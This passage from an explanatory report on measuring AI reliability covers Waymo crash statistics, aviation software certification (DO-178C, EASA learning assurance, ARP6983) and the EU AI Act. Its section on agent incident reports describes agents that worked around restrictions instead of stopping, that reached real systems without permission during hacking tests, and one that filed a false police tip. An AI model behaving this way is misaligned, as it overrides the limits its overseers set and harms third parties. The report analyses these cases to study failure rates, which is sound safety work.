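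An AI system has to be compared with the whole arrangement it would replace. Suppose a clerk makes an error on 1 form in 100 and a supervisor catches 90% of those errors. An AI system that replaces only the clerk can match the old result with an error rate of 1 in 100, provided the supervisor catches its errors equally well. If it replaces both people, its error rate has to be 1 in 1,000. The right comparison may also differ between places. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that several countries struggle to sustain double reading because they have too few breast radiologists. In those countries, a system that matches one good reader could be an improvement.

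An AI agent with the same error rate as a person can still cause more harm if it does more work. If it works a hundred times as fast, it makes a hundred times as many errors an hour. Copies of one model may also make the same errors at the same time, whereas a tired or confused employee usually affects only their own cases.

Engineering targets avoid this problem because they depend on how much harm is tolerable and how often the system is called on, not on how well a person would do. Reactor designers assume that operators will fail fairly often. They don't require an operator to be as reliable as an automatic shutdown system, but add equipment and procedures so that one mistake does not cause an accident. An AI system that replaces the operator could reasonably face a standard based on human performance if all of those protections remain in place. One that replaces the shutdown system should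 meet the shutdown system's target, even if no person could.

Testers can often check a claim of human parity. If people fail at a task once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that an AI system fails no more often. But when analysts' estimates of the human rate differ by a factor of 100, as they did at Halden, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 300 to 30,000. Testers therefore need to measure how often people fail at the same task before they can say how many runs they need to show parity.

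## Records of systems in use

Driverless cars have the best field records of any AI system. US rules require their operators to report crashes, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes how many miles its cars have driven. Dividing crashes by miles gives a failure rate in real use. The public record of AI agents so far contains only accounts of individual failures.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

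*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

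That figure assumes no deaths. If testers allow for one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet's death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles for testers to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries takes 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and suggested pilot schemes as an intermediate step.

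### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals assume that the human rate is exact and that the crashes are independent.

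| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to report a separate result on deaths. At most three of the crashes counted in the table were fatal. If none were, the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national death rate. If all three were, 1.1 would be the observed rate. The record is therefore strong evidence of fewer injuries, but it is not yet enough to show whether the cars are involved in fewer deaths.

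Waymo did this analysis itself, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applies it to the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published an outside check in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The first figure is based on 64 crashes, so its interval is roughly 59% to 75%. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate a rate for any other company because none publishes its driverless miles.

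The two analyses agree on injuries overall, but their results for individual cities differ widely. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The analyses count different crashes, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The percentage reduction in each city also depends heavily on how often human drivers there have injury crashes. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A car with the same crash rate in Phoenix and San Francisco would therefore show a much larger reduction in San Francisco.

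### Disputes over the human benchmark

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to police. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction it reports would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although some of those probably go unreported too.

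Operators of driverless cars have to report much smaller incidents. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. IIHS judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 driverless-system crashes it examined. Comparing all of an operator's reports with police records would therefore make the cars look far worse than they are, but filtering the reports requires judgement.

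Treating towing as a sign of a serious crash, though apparently objective, would overstate the severity of driverless crashes, because fleets tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined reports from all operators and found 791 crashes after which only the driverless car needed towing, compared with 159 after which the other party's vehicle did.

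Waymo excludes freeway driving for both its cars and human drivers, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. Road type therefore limits the scope of the results more than it biases the comparison. The results also don't cover snow, which is rare in these cities, and Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) reports a similar reservation from outside analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record does not support claims about driving outside these conditions.

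Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of its 183 injury crashes, and they fell by only 48% relative to human drivers. However, Jang found that driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead in about 12 rear-end crashes for every 100 in which they were struck (interval 5 to 23), whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. A count restricted to the cars' own mistakes would be lower. A driverless car could cause others to run into it by braking suddenly, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

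Empty cars also complicate the comparison, since nobody was riding in the car in about half of the driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human ones. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

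The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which suits it to judging the effect of replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis, but a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles, comparing Waymo's cars with recent models and with all vehicles. Claims for bodily injury were 90% lower than for recent models and 92% lower than for all vehicles, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The study did not isolate sober drivers.

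### From deaths per mile to failures per hour

To compare these rates with the safety integrity levels, one has to convert miles into hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles becomes

1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × 25 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

That figure falls numerically in the SIL 2 band. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death is almost the same, at 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The human benchmark for such crashes is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

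Crash and death rates alone do not qualify Waymo's cars or human drivers for a safety integrity level (SIL), because SILs limit the rate of dangerous failures, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Most dangerous failures on the road cause no harm because another driver brakes or nobody is in the way. If one in 100 leads to a death, a death rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour implies 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is too many even for SIL 1. Crash rates also include crashes in which the car did not fail, such as when a drunk driver hits a stationary car.

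### A fault that crash statistics missed

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how far the two quantities can differ. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to do so properly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's finding that its cars might slow or stop for the bus, then drive on while the signals still required them to wait. Waymo updated the software by 17 November, said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, and filed a recall in December.

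The incidents continued. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases in Austin, including two from January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

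*Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a January statement by Waymo's chief safety officer that none of the school bus incidents until then had involved a collision. The incidents therefore did not raise Waymo's crash rates, which remained excellent. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and drives past one in 100 of them. That is only one violation per million miles, but a child stepping off a bus as the car approaches would face a 1% risk that it will not wait. The fault also repeats across the fleet because the cars share their software.

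NHTSA's "majority" does not show that the update did nothing. Waymo's total grew from over 220 million miles in March 2026 to 271 million in June, so the fleet drove about as far in those three months as in the period that IIHS studied. More driving can produce more incidents even if the cars have improved. The published version of the filing leaves out the total number of incidents, and a fair test would also need the number of stopped school buses that the cars met before and after the update.

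### Clustered failures and changing software

The intervals for Waymo's crashes assume that one crash makes another no more likely. Field failures often come in clusters, because a new software version, a difficult route or a week of bad weather affects many cars at once. Pan and colleagues tested for this in the 2017–2019 California disengagement records discussed earlier. For each company they fitted a steady monthly trend in disengagements per mile, then compared the actual monthly counts y with the counts μ that the trend predicted:

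φ = Σ[(y − μ)²/μ] / degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are the number of months minus two, because two quantities are fitted, the starting rate and the trend. If failures are independent and the trend is right, φ is about 1. If φ is 3, the variance of the counts is three times what independent failures would produce, so the margin of error has to be √3, or about 1.7, times as wide.

| Company | Monthly change in disengagements per mile | φ | Distinguishable from no change |
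|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 2.03 | No |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.09 | Yes |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 2.99 | Yes |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 1.12 | No |

Waymo appeared to be improving slightly before the adjustment, but afterward the trend was compatible with no improvement. Pan and colleagues advise a company with such a result to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The adjustment widens the margin of error but does not identify what caused the clusters. A change in routes or in the fleet might have caused them.

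Clustering on this scale would not overturn the recent crash results. If Waymo's injury crashes had a φ of 2, the interval around the 82% reduction would widen from 79–85% to about 78–86%. Three serious crashes are too few to show whether such crashes cluster.

Software updates are harder to deal with. Pan and colleagues propose treating each update as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it. Waymo pools the crashes from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few for firm conclusions. Waymo notes that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so fast. The total still combines many different programs, though, and the latest release may be better or worse than their average.

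Waymo would need about 35 million miles before an update and 35 million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that injury crashes had doubled, according to the sample-size formula used earlier to compare agents. At its present pace, that takes about two months on each side. For crashes with serious injury or death, it would need more than 2 billion miles on each side, so even the whole fleet's record cannot show in time that a release has doubled the rate of these crashes. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before each release and says it uses its crash record to check that review afterwards.

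### Incident reports about AI agents

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their agents' failures. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counts 19 published cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, most from May or June. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published the same month, describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

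A single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that an agent cannot do something, and it can also show how the failure arose. Pan and colleagues analyse incidents in which agents being tested for hacking ability reached real systems. The agent got onto the open network, the checks that should have stopped it failed, it acted on systems without permission, and the people running the test were not watching closely enough. Blocking network access, requiring approval for each target and monitoring the test would each have interrupted the sequence at a different point.

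These reports give no failure rate because they omit the number of tasks the agents carried out. If OpenAI's 19 cases came from 10 million tasks, the rate would be about 1 in 500,000. If they came from 10 billion, it would be about 1 in 500 million. The number of failures is also uncertain, because a company can publish only the failures it has noticed. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. A rise in published cases could mean that agents are behaving worse, that people are using them more, or that companies are looking harder for failures.

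The companies also write these accounts themselves, and their wording can affect how an incident is judged. Jang had a language model read driverless-car operators' descriptions of crashes and identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model gave the same answer for only seven of them, apparently because it followed the operators' wording despite instructions to use only the points of contact.

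Researchers can learn something from incidents without knowing how much the systems were used. Jang compared the mix of crash types across all operators and found that the share of crashes involving no other vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones. But a share can be lower because other types of crash are more common. Researchers could similarly count how many of the published agent incidents involved evading a restriction, but the result would depend on which incidents the companies noticed and chose to publish.

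No public record of agents yet matches Waymo's. Pan and colleagues write that the field lacks a long-running log of agent failures that includes exposure, meaning how much the agents were used. The collection of reliability data they used has none for language-model agents. Gray Swan's cheating rates are based on a known number of runs, but they come from designed scenarios. For agents in use, Pan and colleagues recommend defining the failure in advance and recording it with the hours worked or tool calls made, the software version, and the agent's memory and permissions.

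Whether harmful actions are counted per task or per tool call matters because agents' tasks are getting longer. Ten harmful actions in a million tasks of 50 tool calls each come to one per 100,000 tasks, or one per 5 million tool calls. If tasks grow to 500 calls and the rate per call stays the same, the rate per task rises tenfold. A customer who buys finished tasks would see a decline in reliability that the rate per call does not show.

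An operator could estimate the rate of violations from a random sample of completed tasks. If a sample of 3,000 contained no violations, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. Unlike a collection of published incidents, the sample would include failures that nobody had noticed at the time. It would be far too small to measure failures that occur once in a million tasks, so the operator would have to search all the logs automatically for those. If each failure found were confirmed, the number found divided by the number of tasks would be a lower limit on the true rate.

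## Engineering standards and what they require of AI

A new aircraft has no service record when regulators decide whether it may carry passengers, so they have to approve its software on other evidence. Testing cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion flight hours. Safety standards therefore regulate how developers specify, write and check the software. Machine learning does not fit several of these steps, and standards bodies have not yet finished writing replacements.

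### Why standards grade the process

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will jam from the records of similar valves, and they combine such rates to predict how often a whole system will fail. They do not do this for software faults. As Daniels and Tudor note, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software since 2011, states that developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Instead, the standard sets a list of objectives for each design assurance level (DAL), and the list is longer where a failure could do more harm.

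| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Probability limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous (a few deaths or serious injuries) | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major (much smaller safety margins) | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | Looser than 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| E | None | None | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the tests cover every requirement. For 30 objectives at level A but only five at level C, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

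In aircraft certification, probability limits apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems. Developers satisfy DO-178C, the software standard, by completing a list of objectives, not by measuring the software's failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) misreads DO-178C as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds, and proposes something similar for AI regulation.

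Other industries accept different kinds of evidence. IEC 61508 also recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level, but unlike DO-178C, it accepts statistical testing as evidence about software.

### From hazards to requirements

The process starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, acted at the wrong time or gave false information without warning. The most severe outcome sets the DAL. For example, a blank display may be a minor problem if the crew has another one, but showing a believable but wrong altitude could be catastrophic.

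A second method, failure mode and effects analysis, works upwards from the parts. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the consequences and choose a safeguard. The table applies this method to an imaginary agent that renews prescriptions for a pharmacy.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | A tool times out and the agent stops | Patient runs out of medicine | Alert staff to requests still open after a day |
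| Wrong action | Agent opens the record of someone with the same name | Patient gets another person's drug | Compare the date of birth before each order |
| Repeated action | Agent retries after a lost confirmation | Patient gets a double supply | Allow one order per request |
| Outdated action | Agent relies on a dose in its own old notes | Patient gets the wrong dose | Make the agent reread the record first |
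| False report | Agent reports an order it never placed | Nobody notices the missing medicine | Check the order database |

Each safeguard becomes a testable requirement. The quality of the analysis depends on the list in the first column. Engineers have seen most of the few ways a pump can fail, but an agent with a web browser can fail in far more ways. A pharmacy would probably not have listed "gets around a restriction to finish the task" before AI companies began to report such cases.

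A mistake in rating a hazard's severity can pass through every later stage of development. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. The software met its requirements, but after false sensor readings, two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

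### From requirements to tested code

Developers then break the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, and these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. At levels A to C, they have to trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves, and each requirement to its code and tests. This traceability helps them find requirements that have not been implemented and code that serves no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

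The developers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Level C requires the tests to run every statement in the program. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

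Suppose the engine's reverse thrust may deploy only if the pilot has selected it and either the left or the right wheels are carrying weight. Four tests are enough for level A:

| Test | Selected | Left wheels loaded | Right wheels loaded | Deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pilot's selection, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. Each change reverses the result. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests of this kind, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ, so ten conditions take about 11 tests instead of 1,024.

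Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. But even full coverage does not show that the requirements are right. The software on an Airbus A320 allowed reverse thrust only with weight on both its left and right wheels, and tests based on that requirement would have passed. When the aircraft landed at Warsaw in 1993 in a shifting wind, its right wheels touched down several seconds before its left, so braking began late and it ran off the end of the runway.

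### Whether the process delivers the reliability intended

The best evidence for DO-178C is the safety record of airliners, where software written to the standard has very rarely caused an accident by failing to meet its requirements. But that record cannot confirm that software meets the strictest failure-rate target. If a fleet flew 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, 30 times the limit for a single catastrophic condition. The record also depends on pilots and backup systems that caught errors before they did harm.

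It is harder still to show that a higher level gives better software. From level C to level A, the probability limit falls by a factor of 10,000, while the number of objectives rises from 62 to 71. The extra objectives, stricter coverage and independent checks presumably find more faults, but nobody has derived a ten-thousandfold improvement from them. A controlled comparison would require several teams to write the same flight software to different levels and run it long enough to see failures.

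Regulators do not rely wholly on development assurance. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told them it was not enough on its own to rule out a total loss of flight controls from a shared error. The case for development assurance therefore rests partly on experience with programs that people specified in detail and wrote line by line. There is less reason to expect it to work for programs made in another way.

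### Where machine learning breaks the chain

A neural network is software, and the code that runs it is short and ordinary. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and repeats. Developers can trace and test that code to any level they like. But the network's behaviour comes from the weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs match examples.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes how machine learning affects each step of development. Developers often use machine learning when they cannot write down a rule, such as how to recognise a runway in fog, so the requirements are partly implicit in the training data. They can require the network to find the runway to within a metre, but they cannot break that down into low-level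 requirements for particular weights, because changing one weight can affect the response to every image.

Structural coverage fails for neural networks because a network typically uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. In ordinary software, an untested branch shows the developer that some behaviour is unexamined. In a network, unwanted behaviour can depend on weights that every test has already used, so coverage does not reveal it.

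Developers also usually train a network on powerful machines and then convert it for a small computer on the aircraft, where rounding or a different software library can change its outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that trained networks nevertheless respond in similar ways to similar inputs. This fairly describes many small networks with fixed weights, but not language models.

### Learning assurance in Europe

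EASA replaces the steps that no longer work with a process called learning assurance. Developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs as required on inputs it has not seen. The evidence comes from the data and the results rather than the code. Developers define the conditions in which the network will work, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They then measure performance on the test data and show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. They record every step so that an investigator can reconstruct how a particular version was made.

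EASA wants the data to cover the operating conditions without gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains one approach EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of each condition into intervals and check that every combination has enough data. With four conditions, such as height, speed, visibility and angle of the sun, and ten intervals for each, there are 10,000 combinations, and with ten conditions there are 10 billion. The paper says that providing evidence of completeness is a significant engineering hurdle in such cases.

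EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the network could be on new inputs than in testing. A simple version uses n independent test cases drawn from the operating conditions:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 cases, a 0.5% observed error rate and δ = 0.05, the true error rate is below about 1.7%. DO-178C avoids failure rates for software, but learning assurance reintroduces them, along with the limits of testing. To give fewer than 10⁻⁵ wrong outputs an hour, a neural network that reads ten camera images a second would have to misread fewer than one in 3.6 billion. No realistic test set could demonstrate that rate, so the rest of the system has to tolerate individual errors.

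Because of these gaps, EASA decided to initially accept only systems whose machine-learning parts contain no DAL A or B items. The networks must also learn offline from labelled examples (supervised learning). Being part of a larger system does not automatically lower a network's DAL.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) separately classifies AI by how much it decides. Level 0 systems process information with no link to a decision, level 1 systems assist people, and level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The AI level does not measure how bad a failure would be, so a level 1 system could in principle need a high DAL if pilots had no other way to check its advice.

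The formal rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers levels 1 and 2, on 10 November 2025. The proposal includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the general framework to each part of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Comments closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

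Alongside the rules, EASA publishes technical guidance in a series of concept papers. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue for comment. The draft extends the guidance to level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. Approvals may still be far off. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a Spanish flight school says EASA expects no level 2 approvals before 2035 and none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

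The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits than EASA. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This conflicts with level 2 as EASA defines it. The association also considers AI systems unsuitable for such work if nobody can follow their reasoning, which would exclude most large neural networks regardless of their test results. EASA is more flexible, asking for explanations suited to the people who need them and expecting additional safety measures when a model can't be fully understood.

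### The FAA's case-by-case route

*Technical Discipline*, a page on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) machine-learning work, likewise states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But the FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. An applicant describes its system and agrees with the FAA, in a document called an issue paper, on what evidence will satisfy the existing regulations.

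Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network does the job of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning, though one of these researchers works for Collins.

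It was an unusually easy case. The function is DAL D because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. At that level DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing of code to low-level requirements, so two of the steps that machine learning breaks did not apply. Developers could presumably also use the old algorithm to calculate the right answer for any number of test inputs, a reference that doesn't exist for a network that recognises obstacles.

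The FAA distinguishes a model that has finished learning from one that continues to learn in use, and will start with the first kind. In meetings with industry, it has listed the properties it expects applicants to turn into requirements:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error, and the statistical confidence in its outputs
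- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA has paid for research on higher levels. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft straight on the runway after touchdown. They assumed DAL A to make the exercise demanding. They argue for three "overarching properties" in place of a list of development objectives. Intent means the specification captures what people need, correctness means the product meets the specification, and innocuity means anything else the product does is harmless.

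Innocuity serves the same purpose as structural coverage, which is to find behaviour that nobody asked for, but it does not depend on lines of code. Demonstrating it for a network is difficult because developers cannot list everything the network has learned. Paul and colleagues handle part of the risk by placing requirements on the surrounding system. Their earlier example was a DAL D function, whose failure would have minor consequences, and they describe the new work as a foundation that needs further testing. The new work is not FAA policy and covers only networks trained by supervised learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

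### A joint standard for machine learning

Aircraft makers want one machine-learning standard that American and European regulators both accept, as both accept DO-178C. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a layer between the requirements for the whole system and the standards for software and hardware. Developers would specify, train and verify the machine-learning component in this layer, then follow DO-178C for the code that runs it.

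According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides SAE International and EUROCAE showed to the FAA, the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning in models that stop learning before use, at DAL C or below. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives level A or B, for which the committee has not agreed on guidance.

Progress has been slow. The first ballot, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The web page of the European group, EUROCAE's WG-114, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on reinforcement learning and on worked examples are due in June 2027.

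The draft also leaves a tension unresolved, because the slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, yet they treat safety as performance above a threshold with some accepted error. A network that meets a 99% accuracy requirement counts as correct even though it gives wrong outputs every day. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. This objection is strong because the process is least informative when a model's behaviour comes from data rather than from a design that people can review.

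### Standards for industrial machines and cars

IEC 61508 mentions AI only briefly. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in software for safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives broader advice on AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes: existing safety standards are enough to assure class I, class II requires additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for class III. The report also considers how a system uses the AI, since a network that triggers an emergency stop needs far more evidence than one that operates separately from the safety function.

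A technical report can only contain guidance, but ISO and IEC have been drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, that would contain requirements. Under either document, someone still has to find a method that works before a model can count as class II.

ISO 26262, one of several standards that car makers use together, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a brake controller that stops responding. It grades them from A to D by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Grade D, the strictest, has a target of 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. As in aviation, the target does not apply to software faults.

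A driverless car can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned. Its camera may work perfectly while its software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, which plausibly include Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses. The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to make known hazardous situations safe enough and search for unknown ones. They also have to justify the remaining risk, but the standard sets no universal limit on it.

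ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components, with guidance on data, training, testing and monitoring in use. UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to produce an assurance case that covers a long list of hazards, but it does not prescribe a design process or a minimum score. This makes it the most adaptable of these standards, but it also means that two companies could both comply while accepting quite different levels of risk.

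### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in regulated products. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs distort its later learning.

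The article sets no numerical thresholds. A provider could comply by declaring 92% accuracy if that is appropriate to the system's purpose, but the Act does not define "appropriate" for any use. It leaves the technical detail to European standards. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that companies may choose whether to follow them. The Act also asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

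As passed in 2024, the Act set these requirements to take effect in August 2026 for the uses it lists as high-risk, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The Act requires aviation rules to take Article 15 into account but does not apply it to aircraft directly. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains the article. Hazard assessments and DALs will therefore determine what "appropriate" means in aviation, making the word much more definite there than for software that ranks job applications.

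### Whether any of them could cover a general-purpose language model

None of these standards could assure a language model for every use. The first obstacle is the hazard assessment, which needs a stated function. The same kind of error may do no harm in a recipe but could kill in a drug dose, so a model sold for any purpose has no single worst outcome from which to set an assurance level. The Act makes a similar distinction by applying Article 15 to high-risk systems but not to the general-purpose models inside them, whose providers have separate duties.

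The training method is another obstacle, because developers of language models usually follow the initial training on text with reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes. In 2024 EASA included language models in the scope of its long-term plan but left them out of the guidance it published that year. In its June 2026 announcement, EASA listed reinforcement learning and symbolic AI among the additions but did not list language models. It did put language models on the agenda of its September conference.

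Even without these exclusions, the data requirements would be hard to meet. A developer can divide a runway camera's operating conditions into ranges of height and visibility, but nobody has an equivalent set of dimensions for everything a person might type. Aviation regulators also expect the software and the computer to stay as they were when approved. Any change requires a new impact analysis, which a developer cannot do if a provider updates a rented model without notice.

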